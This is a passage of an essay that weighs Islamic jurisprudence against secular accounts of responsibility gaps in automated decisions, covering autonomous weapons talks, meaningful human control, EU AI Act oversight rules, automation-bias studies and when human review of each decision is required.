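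Fasting for two months is such an act. Unlike agent-regret, it is a duty, so the driver owes it whether he is devastated or indifferent. It also has an end, so the Muslim driver knows, once he finishes, that he has done what God asked of him, whereas Williams's driver cannot know when he has done enough.

Both ideas depend on there being a driver. Williams relies on the difference between the driver and everyone else, and the Hanafis rely on much the same difference when they limit expiation to the direct killer. Automation removes the driver. The taxi firm's dispatcher and engineers are all a little closer to the death than a bystander, but none of them is in the driver's position, and it is not obvious that any of them would or should feel what the driver felt.

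### Volunteering to be responsible

Some philosophers therefore propose that people voluntarily accept responsibility. Lima and colleagues describe Champagne and Tonkens's proposal that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for what an autonomous weapon does, and they compare it with carmakers' pledges to take responsibility for accidents their cars cause. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) recommends "shared responsibilization", in which the people involved in medical AI voluntarily take on some responsibility for errors that are not strictly their fault.

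Whether Islamic ethics allows this depends on what the volunteer takes on. He may promise to pay, as Abu Qatada took over a dead man's debt. He can also promise to investigate, apologise and explain, and he must then do so, since the Qur'an commands people to keep their agreements (5:1). But he can't become guilty by volunteering. A general who offers in advance to stand trial for whatever the weapon does is making an offer like al-Walid's, though with better motives, and a court that punished him on that basis would be punishing an innocent man.

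A secular defender could answer that an innocent person's willingness to take the blame is worth something to the victims. That may be true of an apology, but it seems much less true of a prison sentence, and Danaher's worry about scapegoats also applies to willing ones.

### Explanations, and work that is nobody's job

God's knowledge does little by itself to close the two accountability gaps. God knows why the benefits software refused the woman's claim, but she does not, and neither does the official she telephones. Islamic practice has not treated the Last Judgment as a reason to postpone such questions. Al-Bukhari reports that the Prophet sent a man to collect alms and went through the accounts with him on his return. The man kept back part of what he had brought, saying it had been given to him as gifts. The Prophet asked whether the gifts would have come if he had stayed in his parents'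 house, then raised the matter in a public sermon. An agency that buys software it cannot explain makes this kind of questioning harder, and its officials are answerable for that decision.

The doctrine has most to offer on active responsibility. Jurists recognise a communal duty, or *fard kifaya*, such as washing and burying the dead. If some people do it, the rest are excused. If nobody does, everyone who knew of the need and could have met it has sinned. Suppose nobody at the benefits office has the job of checking refusals for errors. In most organisations that would excuse each employee, and on a secular account nobody might be responsible. Under a communal duty, everyone who knew the check was missing, and could have made it or raised the alarm, is guilty.

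Danaher defends responsibility gaps partly because they can spare people terrible choices. The Islamic tradition has great sympathy for people who want to avoid such choices. In Abu Dawud's collection, someone appointed as a judge is described as "slaughtered without a knife", and Abu Hanifa is said to have gone to prison rather than accept the post. But he could refuse because others would serve. If every qualified person refused, they would all be sinning. An official who lets a machine allocate the last hospital bed because she cannot bear to choose has a respectable motive, but if all her colleagues do the same, nobody is left to perform the duty.

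### Objections to relying on the Judgment

An injured person may object that a trial after death gives her nothing now. The best answer is the Khaybar case, reported by al-Bukhari and Muslim. 'Abdallah ibn Sahl, a Muslim, was found dead at Khaybar, and his family suspected the Jewish inhabitants. The relatives had seen nothing, so they could not swear to who had killed him, and they would not accept the suspects' oaths of innocence. The Prophet did not want the death to go without compensation, so he paid the family a hundred camels himself, even though nobody could identify a culprit. One version says the camels came from the public alms. Matthias describes a similar arrangement when he remarks that society bears the cost of faultless accidents.

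Payment will not satisfy a victim who wants someone to blame, and the tradition can offer her only consolation. Mu'tazili theologians held that God must compensate every creature, including animals, for suffering it did not deserve. Sunnis who disagreed held that God owes no one anything, but they cite a hadith that He forgives some of a believer's sins for every hurt, even the prick of a thorn. In both views the victim's compensation does not depend on anyone's guilt, though this will mean nothing to her if she does not believe it.

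The second difficulty is that a parliament whose members disagree about God cannot justify a law by His judgment. Muslim jurists can accept this more easily than one might think, because most of the law of damage never relied on divine judgment. Ottoman state courts applied the Majalla to Muslims, Christians and Jews alike, and none of them needed to believe in the Resurrection to see why a man should pay for breaking his neighbour's lamp. But divine judgment and expiation do not carry over to secular law. No court can promise citizens that a guilty engineer who hid the evidence will still answer for it, and expiation is between the killer and God. A secular state could perhaps invite someone in the driver's position to perform a recognised act of amends, but it would need its own reasons for doing so.

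The third objection is that believers may behave no better than anyone else. A manager can believe sincerely in the Last Judgment and still choose the cheapest setting. The tradition does not deny this. According to a saying attributed to the caliph 'Uthman, God restrains through the ruler people whom He does not restrain through the Qur'an, and Muslim states have had judges, market inspectors and auditors as well as preachers. Belief gives the manager a reason to be careful even when nobody will ever check, which an auditor can't give her, but it is not a reason for the ministry to stop checking.

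## What does meaningful human control require, and can people provide it?

A ministry that keeps checking its software has to decide what the checks are for. A common answer is that they should keep the system under "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British campaign group, began using the phrase about autonomous weapons in 2013. Veluwenkamp (2022) notes in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that it has since spread to many other fields, where it means the kind of control that prevents responsibility gaps.

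An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once a person has switched it on. The operator may not know which target it will strike, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Scholars disagreed about what human control of such a weapon requires. Mary Ellen O'Connell and Peter Asaro wanted a human decision shortly before each attack. Mark Roorda thought that commanders kept enough control if they followed NATO's targeting procedures before launching the weapon.

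### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) bases its general account of control on the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an act if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic who knows he should help someone in the street but can't go out fails the first test, and a brainwashed man fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machine as part of the process by which people act, and from this they derive two conditions for control.

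The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts those reasons depend on. Suppose a commander wants to spare children. Her weapon tracks the relevant fact if it would detect children at the target whenever they were there, and would not report them when they weren't. It must also act on her reason by holding fire if children are there.

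A good record is not enough to show tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that told wolves from huskies in photographs by looking for snow, because most wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The benefits software may work similarly. If it counts every deposit as income, it will be right about most claimants, whose deposits are mostly wages, and wrong about the woman whose brother lent her money.

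The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be able to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold those effects against her. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how an organisation can fail this condition without anyone meaning harm, because each group meets only part of it. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

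Neither condition requires a person to approve each act. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can be in control without being close to the event in space or time. A system may also track the reasons of its designers or of legislators. Sometimes the easiest way to improve tracking is to simplify the surroundings, for example by giving driverless cars their own lanes if they can't deal safely with cyclists.

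They were much less satisfied than Roorda with existing practice. In 2018 they doubted that any weapon could tell a civilian from one who seemed to be taking up arms. They also doubted that a general could properly weigh a weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the laws of war, its vulnerability to tampering and the training of its operators just because official procedure required it.

An act can be under meaningful human control in this sense and still be wrong. A commander who uses a weapon because she knows it cannot obey the laws of war satisfies both conditions and commits a crime. Likewise, the manager who chose the cheapest setting because it refuses people who won't appeal has her software under meaningful human control.

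### Control and taklif

Tracing requires some of the same things as taklif. The person must be able to understand, and she must be in a position to know that she can be judged, roughly as a mukallaf is once the message has reached him. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the idea of tracing from cases like the drunk driver, who is in no state to control his car but chose to drink. Most classical jurists similarly held a man who got drunk by choice answerable for a killing he committed while drunk, although the pen is lifted from the sleeper and the insane.

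Taklif, however, applies to a sane adult in every situation, whether or not she understands software, while tracing connects a particular person to a particular system. The manager of the benefits office is fully accountable before God for her choices, but if she does not know how the program treats loans, the program may still be outside meaningful human control.

The two accounts also differ about people who don't feel responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a weapon may be out of control, regardless of the law, if its commanders don't regard its acts as theirs, and that there is a responsibility gap if nobody meets the tracing condition. In Islamic ethics, never having thought of the refusals as her doing doesn't excuse a manager, just as never having learned to recognise bad coins doesn't excuse al-Ghazali's merchant. So a failure of tracing may itself be a wrong for which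 the people who allowed it will answer.

### Dignity

Someone could accept all this and still object to autonomous weapons in principle. The Holy See, for example, has taken the view that letting a machine control whether a person lives or dies is wrong, however good the machine is. Writers usually defend this view by appealing to human dignity. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised the issue in a 2013 report and developed the argument later. He held that an autonomous weapon reduces its target to data, and that the target cannot appeal to an attacker's humanity.

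Like Susienka's demand for a decision-maker who appreciates what is at stake, this argument supports the delegation claim without relying on the verse on burdens, because the wrong lies in who made the decision.

Critics reply that ordinary war often lacks dignity too. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, has questioned whether death by bombing or machine-gun fire respects the victim more than death by an autonomous weapon. The crew of a long-range gun never see the people they kill, and those people can't appeal to them. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, expects that machines could eventually behave better than soldiers, who sometimes kill from fear or revenge. Amanda Sharkey, who opposes autonomous weapons, concludes that dignity should not be the main argument against them, partly because other weapons also violate it.

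Muslims have their own reasons to care about dignity, since in 17:70 God says He has honoured the children of Adam. But an early case shows that a human decision may do little to protect the victim. Al-Bukhari and Muslim both report that Usama ibn Zayd caught up with an enemy, who then declared that there is no god but God. Usama killed him anyway. When the Prophet rebuked him, Usama said the man had spoken only from fear of the weapon, and the Prophet asked whether he had opened the man's heart to find out. In 4:94 God tells fighters to make sure of the facts and not to reject someone who offers them peace.

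Usama stood in front of the man, heard his appeal and dismissed it. A machine with a firm rule about surrender might have spared the man. A defender of the dignity argument can answer that Usama at least could have relented, and that the Prophet could reproach him for not doing so. This seems right, but it favors soldiers who can see and hear the enemy, and would also count against much modern artillery.

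### The talks in Geneva

Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In early September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on a non-binding text after three years of work. The group's chair summarized it at a meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said that the text requires human control and judgment, that people must be able to understand a weapon's use and likely effects, and that the text includes measures on responsibility.

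Campaigners were disappointed with the text. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States weakened it, and it lost its references to ethical considerations, predictability, explainability and traceability. The states kept the general demand for control but removed several terms that would have helped a court enforce it. At the later meeting, Russia said that each state should choose its own forms of control. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States also sought flexibility about human judgment.

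In October, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the five votes against it came from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. The treaty's review conference met in Geneva in November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on a rule book, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. The experts now have two more years and will also recommend whether it should be binding.

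None of the five states that voted no has a Muslim majority. Pakistan was the first country to call for a ban, in 2013, and by 2020 Human Rights Watch also listed Algeria, Djibouti, Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Morocco and Palestine as supporters. The Associated Press of Pakistan's *Pakistan pushes for talks for regulating autonomous weapons systems* reports that Pakistan appealed to a "handful of states" to stop opposing talks on a binding prohibition.

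Pakistan argues for human control mostly on security grounds, which do not depend on taklif. In 2025 it told the UN committee on disarmament that AI without guardrails could speed up decisions beyond human control. Arab News' *Pakistan urges UN governance of military AI* (2025) reports that its defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, warned the Security Council that September that AI without human control could destabilise the global order. The news site CW Pakistan describes a call in the same debate to prohibit applications that lack meaningful human control, because AI shortens the time for diplomacy.

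Muslim-majority states have not all agreed with Pakistan. When the same UN committee voted on a milder resolution in 2023, Mali and Niger opposed it, and Iran, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained. Türkiye exports armed drones. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, which they could program to attack without a data link to its operator. The manufacturer's chief executive said the drone cannot attack without an operator's command.

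### Article 14

The most detailed legal rule on human control of civilian systems is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024. It applies to "high-risk" systems, including those public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. It would cover the benefits office if that office were in the EU. The Act doesn't apply to military systems.

Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

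- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop it

A separate article obliges organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

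The office could comply without an official reading every file, provided that someone suitable watched the system and could intervene. The main exception is for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from such a system before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for the police and border authorities.

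These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. An applicant who receives an automated refusal before December 2027 can't rely on Article 14.

Article 14 resembles both conditions for control because it calls for people who understand the system and can make it respond to their reasons. It leaves open whether ordinary officials with a queue of claims to clear can do this.

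### How well people oversee machines

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies that called for such oversight. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide it, and that the policies do harm because they make faulty systems look safe. An agency can buy a dubious program, assign an official to oversee it and call the arrangement responsible. Green would require the agency to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public could then examine the agency's case and reject it.

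The largest body of evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024), which pools 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

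Whether people and AI did better together than either did alone depended on which was better to begin with. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People who are good at a task seem to know when to trust the AI, while people who are worse than the AI often overrule it when it is right.

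Suppose the benefits software drafts 300 decisions and gets 3 wrong. An official checks them all, catches 2 of the 3 errors, and wrongly reverses 5% of the 297 correct drafts. He has removed 2 errors and added about 15. The office may prefer these new errors to wrongful refusals if they mostly give money to people who don't qualify.

These experiments don't settle what officials should do. Most tested accuracy on short tasks, with systems older than today's. They also didn't measure whether a refused claimant could find someone to listen to her, which is another reason to have an official.

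Newer studies of automation bias help explain why reviewers miss mistakes. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each taken 20 hours of AI training. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult a chatbot's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors scored an average of 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 20.7). The trial was small and used written cases rather than real patients, but the result is discouraging for a law that relies on trained people staying aware of the bias.

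Knowing more about AI may still help. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Officials with only brief training might therefore be the most likely to rely on AI too much.

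The way an office organises the work can also affect how well people catch AI errors. Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people an image-labelling task with AI suggestions. When participants had to correct any suggestion they marked as wrong, they were more likely to accept wrong ones. It would therefore be a bad design for the benefits office to let staff approve a draft with one click but require a written justification to reject it.

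In three experiments in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found that participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. The last experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, took place soon after a scandal in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The scandal may have made the civil servants wary. The result also suggests that part of the problem predates AI, because officials have long signed reports from experts they felt unable to question.

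### The moral crumple zone

An overseer who can't prevent an error may still take the blame for it. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. They made serious mistakes. She objects that public discussion focused on those mistakes and paid less attention to a system that had left the pilots with little to do until it failed.

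Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The software detected Herzberg almost six seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to stay off while the computer was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. A driver watching the road might have braked in time, and Vasquez was at fault for not watching. But Uber had given one person a dull job that people are known to do badly, and had supervised her too little.

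The verse on burdens would forbid a court to punish an operator who had no power to prevent the harm, but the Islamic rules on compensation offer less protection. An official who approves the software's wrong refusal may count as the direct doer and have to pay for it, unless a court accepts that he had good reason to rely on the software, as a judge does when he relies on witnesses who later retract their testimony.

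Even the person whom the system judges can end up in the crumple zone. Lima and colleagues argue that automatic explanations can give people a false sense of control over a decision, which can lead others to hold them responsible for it. The benefits software might tell the woman that it refused her because her deposits were too high, and somebody could then say that she should have known to put the loan in another account.

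### How much one person supervises

All these difficulties grow with the number of decisions per overseer. Robotics researchers, including Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, use the term fan-out for the number of machines one person can look after. If a machine can work alone for *N* minutes and then needs *I* minutes of attention, fan-out is about 1 + *N*/*I*. One person can manage 10 agents that work for 45 minutes and need 5 minutes of checking, or 46 if he cuts each check to 1 minute. A company can raise fan-out either by building agents that need less help or by checking them less, and the number alone doesn't show which it has done.

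Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of some 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. The assistants respond when a car requests guidance and don't watch every journey, so this is general supervision, and it relies on the car to detect when it needs help. In the street vendor case, the taxi misread the road without detecting its error, so it would not have contacted an assistant.

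Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a coding agent that by default asks permission before taking many kinds of action. The company reported in March 2026 that users approve 93% of these requests. Most of the requests may well deserve approval, but a person who approves them that often is likely to stop reading them. Anthropic gave this fatigue as a reason for letting a second program screen the actions instead.

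In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch the agent and step in rather than approve each step. That might be better control, but the figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

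Even when an office requires a person to approve each case, that person may spend almost no time on it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months with the help of a program that flagged mismatches between diagnoses and treatments. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An official who signs 300 refusals an hour would spend ten times as long on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said the process only sped up payment for routine procedures.

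The same thing can happen when lives are at stake. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said that, early in the war in Gaza, they had often spent about 20 seconds on each person a program called Lavender had marked as a militant, mainly to check that the target was a man. They said they knew the program was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts examine each target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, a human approved each target, as O'Connell and Asaro demanded, but the approval didn't depend on the most important fact, whether the man was a fighter.

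## Must a human review every decision, or is it enough to answer for the system?

It is not obvious that Islamic ethics requires a human to review every decision an AI system makes. Under a rule of full review, a competent person judges each case before the system's output takes effect. People who ask for human review want more than formal approval, which an army can report for every target even if its officers get only 20 seconds for each. The alternative is ultimate answerability, under which identified people answer for whatever the system does without judging each case.

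### The case for review

The best textual support for reviewing every decision is Qur'an 17:36, which warns that God will question people who follow what they have no knowledge of. Suppose the benefits software was right about 99 claims in 100 last year. The manager knows this, but she knows nothing about the woman whose brother lent her money and who loses her housing support.

A defender of review can add that God counts deeds one at a time. In Qur'an 50:18, a watcher records every word a person speaks. If the software is only the manager's instrument, she has made several thousand refusals without paying attention to any of them. The more firmly a jurist insists that the software is only a tool, the harder it is for him to argue that her only deed was switching it on.

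How much 17:36 requires depends on what counts as knowledge. Jurists who rejected legal analogy cited the verse against it because its conclusions are only probable. Al-Razi answered that requiring certainty would forbid much that Muslims lawfully do. They rely on testimony, fatwas, medical treatment, estimates of the value of damaged goods, and a traveller's best guess at the direction of Mecca, none of which gives certainty. On his view, the manager could presumably act on the output of a well-tested program.

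A defender of review can accept al-Razi's list and still object to some software, because a witness saw this defendant, whereas a low credit score means that people who resemble this applicant often failed to repay. This is a good objection to predictions, but it does not apply to a program that correctly adds up the woman's own income.

Early commentators read the verse more narrowly. Al-Tabari quotes Qatada, who took it to mean that people should not claim to have seen, heard or known something when they have not. Al-Tabari takes it as a ban on saying things about people without knowledge. On either reading, a manager might not violate the verse if she tells applicants plainly that no official has read their files and if what the letters say about them is well founded, but an official who signs "I have considered this claim" after 12 seconds does violate it.

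### The case for answering for the whole

The main text on the other side is the hadith in which the Prophet calls everyone a shepherd responsible for his flock. His examples are a ruler, a man in his household, a woman in her husband's house, and a servant in charge of his master's property. The Arabic for "responsible" is *mas'ul*, which literally means "questioned" and is also the last word of Qur'an 17:36. People are questioned in the verse about what they followed, and in the hadith about how their flock fared.

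AbuTaleb and colleagues conclude from the hadith that avoiding legal liability is not enough for developers and executives, but they do not infer that an executive must approve each output. The Prophet could not have reviewed the decisions of a governor in Yemen, because Yemen was weeks away by camel.

Answering for others was still a heavy responsibility. In a hadith on Hadith Unlocked's *Etiquettes of Judements*, anyone who commands even ten people comes to the Judgment in chains, where his justice frees him or his injustice destroys him. The House of Islam's *The Offices of Commander and Qadi* quotes another hadith, from al-Bukhari and Muslim, in which a ruler who commands piety and acts justly earns a reward, and one who does otherwise bears the guilt.

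But the people below these rulers were accountable too, like the servant in the hadith, who is himself a shepherd. When software makes the decisions, no accountable person is that close to each one.

But a real flock has no taklif either, and jurists worked out what a hired shepherd owes. Ibn Qudama holds that he does not pay for animals that die unless he was at fault, for example by sleeping while they graze, letting them wander far off, or losing sight of them. So a shepherd does not have to direct every step a sheep takes, but he must keep watch over the flock. Ultimate answerability is a much weaker duty than this if it means only that a manager accepts blame when somebody complains.

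### 'Umar and the good governor

The caliph 'Umar is said to have taken a position between the two rules. He asked some people whether he would have done his duty if he appointed the best man he knew over them and ordered him to be just. They said yes. 'Umar said no, not until he had checked the man's work to see whether he had followed the order.

The text on Hadith Unlocked comes from al-Bayhaqi, an eleventh-century collector, and the historian Ibn 'Asakir also recorded it. The site's machine translation has 'Umar appoint "the most knowledgeable person", but the Arabic means the best man he knows. Al-Bayhaqi's chain of transmission goes back only to Tawus, a scholar from Yemen who died around 724, eighty years after 'Umar. Tawus almost certainly never heard 'Umar speak, so at least one transmitter is missing. Even with a complete chain, this would be a companion's saying and not the Prophet's,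 and jurists disagree about how much weight such sayings carry. The report is too weak to support a ruling by itself.

There is better evidence that 'Umar examined his governors' work. Al-Bukhari reports that when the people of Kufa complained about their governor, Sa'd ibn Abi Waqqas, 'Umar replaced him and sent men to ask about him in every mosque in the city. In The Fountain's *The Governor with Four Faults*, a popular retelling, people from Hims in Syria complained during the pilgrimage season that, among other things, their governor, Sa'id ibn 'Amir, came to his office late every morning. 'Umar questioned him in front of them. Sa'id explained that his wife was ill and they had no servant, so he had to make the bread before he left home.

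In both stories 'Umar reviewed the work afterwards rather than approving it in advance. He also asked the people it affected, and in the second story he let the governor explain. A count of late mornings would have made Sa'id look idle, just as it would have made the warehouse worker look idle when he was taking his daughter to hospital.

By this standard, the manager of the benefits office must choose good software, configure it fairly, keep examining its refusals, and speak to some of the people it refused. But 'Umar was checking whether the governor had obeyed a just order, and the manager's own order may be unjust. If she chose the cheapest setting, an examination might find that the software did exactly what she told it to, so somebody else has to examine her order as well.

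The duty to choose well comes before the duty to examine. *Authority*, a collection of sayings about rulers, includes a hadith that whoever appoints a man when the group contains someone more pleasing to God has betrayed God, His Messenger and the believers. Critics have doubted its chain of transmission, but Ibn Taymiyya built on it in his treatise on government. The hadith compares people by how pleasing they are to God, so using it to argue for software that makes fewer mistakes than the available clerks would stretch it.

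### When review is only a signature

If it takes six minutes to read a housing claim properly, an official can read ten an hour, and an office that processes 300 an hour needs thirty officials. If the ministry pays for only one, she has 12 seconds for each claim, but the ministry can still say that a human reviews every decision.

This arrangement appears to satisfy those who want review, but it is hard to reconcile with 6:164. The manager decided that one official would be enough, and the official could not have caught most of the errors. Yet her name is on the letters, so the applicants, the newspapers and perhaps a court will treat her as the person who refused. She bears a burden that belongs to the people who designed and deployed the system.

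A signature cannot transfer the manager's guilt to the official, but it can make people believe it has. Anyone who then punishes the official for the manager's choice breaks the rule the Prophet gave the father and son. Al-Walid offered to carry other people's burdens, but the official may not know she is carrying any. Token review is worse than no review in this respect, because without it the complaints would go to the manager.

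The official bears some guilt too. By signing, she claimed to have made a judgment she had not made, which is the offence Qatada finds in 17:36. In a sermon in *Imam Ali and Political Leadership*, 'Ali compares an ignorant judge to something caught in a spider's web, "not knowing whether he was right or wrong". But her guilt for the false signature does not reduce the manager's. An official who cannot afford to resign could at least tell her superiors, in writing, that she is not reading the files.

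Rehman and Khalid argue that rules on oversight are incomplete unless the people applying them have a well-formed conscience. This applies to the official, since a conscientious person would object to signing. But the manager's conscience matters more, because even a conscientious official cannot read a file in 12 seconds.

A defender of review can object that this argument applies only to sham review, and that the office should hire thirty officials or automate less. That is correct for some decisions. But an office without enough staff to review everything will usually comply by signing decisions without reviewing them, which counts against requiring review everywhere. Review is real only if the reviewer has the evidence, enough time to read it, and the power to stop the decision without suffering for it.

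The single official could make better use of her time by reading a random sample of files. At ten an hour for a 35-hour week, she would read 350 of the 10,500 claims. If 1% of the decisions are wrong, she can expect to see three or four of the 105 errors. That may be enough for her to notice that two of the wrong refusals involved loans from relatives, and the office can then correct the program. Sampling doesn't help the other hundred people that week, so each of them also needs to be able to have a person read their file on request.

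### A graded answer

Classical jurists wrote no rules for automated decisions, but their rules on other subjects suggest that whether a human must review each decision depends on the kind of act and the consequences of a mistake.

| Kind of act | What a person must do | Classical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Acts whose purpose lies in the person who performs them, such as prayer, oaths and testimony | Perform the act | Al-Shatibi and al-Qarafi on proxies |
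| Acts that do someone serious harm that nobody can undo, such as an execution | Judge the case beforehand, with the evidence | 'Ali's instructions to Shurayh; the rule that doubt prevents fixed punishments |
| Routine acts | Answer for the system, examine its work and put mistakes right | The shepherd hadith; 'Umar's treatment of his governors |

The second row relies on instructions to Shurayh, a judge in Kufa who served under several caliphs. According to a report on Hadith Unlocked, 'Umar told Shurayh on appointing him not to ask anyone about matters that were clear to him in God's Book. In *Imam Ali and Political Leadership*, which draws on Shi'i collections, 'Ali tells the same judge not to carry out a verdict on retaliation, a fixed penalty or the rights of Muslims without referring it to him first. But 'Ali told Malik al-Ashtar, whom he appointed governor of Egypt, to choose his judges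 carefully and then check their decisions often.

'Ali therefore asked for advance review in some cases and regular checks in others. This division is not clear-cut. "The rights of Muslims" could cover an ordinary debt, and in a version from Ja'far al-Sadiq, 'Ali's condition applies to every verdict Shurayh gave. That version is the closest classical precedent for reviewing every decision, but it concerns one judge, and 'Ali may have had particular doubts about him.

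The rule about doubt is more widely accepted. Al-Tirmidhi records a saying from 'A'isha that Muslims should avert fixed punishments as far as they can, because it is better for a ruler to err in pardoning than in punishing. He thought the version that attributes these words to her was sounder than the one that attributes them to the Prophet. Jurists still accept the principle almost unanimously, and it explains why the seriousness of a mistake should affect who has to review the case.

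### A death sentence

The rules for judges already bar software from passing a death sentence or replacing a hearing of the witnesses. 'Ali's instruction also requires a second person to examine the verdict before anyone carries it out.

Egypt has a similar rule today. A criminal court must ask the Grand Mufti for his opinion before it passes a death sentence, though it need not follow his advice. This kind of review can become a formality too. In 2014 a court in Minya referred 529 defendants to the mufti at once and set a hearing for the following month, which left little time to consider each man's case.

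The rule about doubt suggests one good use for software. A program might notice that two witnesses contradict each other about the time of a killing. The judge should take the point seriously even though it comes from a machine, since any real doubt can save the defendant. But he must not treat a program's confidence that a doubt is unfounded as a reason to proceed with an execution.

### A refused loan, and a refused benefit

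Refusing a loan is usually routine for a bank, since nobody has a right to borrow another person's money and the applicant can try elsewhere. A bank can let software refuse loans if it examines the results and corrects errors. But if the software wrongly records that an applicant defaulted on a debt and the bank shares this with other lenders, the bank has made an accusation about him without knowledge, which Qur'an 17:36 forbids on al-Tabari's reading. A person ought to check any record of a default before the bank passes it on.

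The benefits office needs to be more careful than the bank, because the woman has a legal claim to the money. The office can pay her what it owes later, but it cannot undo an eviction. Since a wrong refusal may do lasting harm and a wrong payment rarely does, the office could let the software approve claims and require an official to read the file before each refusal. If the software proposes to refuse 60 of the 300 claims it processes in an hour, reading those files at six minutes each takes six hours of work, instead of thirty for all 300. Officials would then have time to review refusals properly, though they would still need to sample the approvals for fraud.

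AbuTaleb and colleagues suggest a similar design rule, that religious software should send personal questions to a qualified scholar. Both rules depend on sorting cases correctly, and a refusal is easier to recognise than a personal question.

### A spam filter

A spam filter belongs in the last row of the table. To review every decision, its owner would have to read all the messages, and then he would not need the filter. He is responsible for it as a shepherd is for his flock, and he meets that responsibility by checking the spam folder now and then, particularly if he is expecting something important.

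Small changes can make the filter's mistakes more serious. If it deletes messages instead of setting them aside, the owner cannot correct its errors. If a hospital uses one to sort messages from patients, a false positive could lead to someone's death, so a person should read anything the filter marks for deletion. The grade therefore depends on how the software is used, not on its type.

### An agent that runs for days

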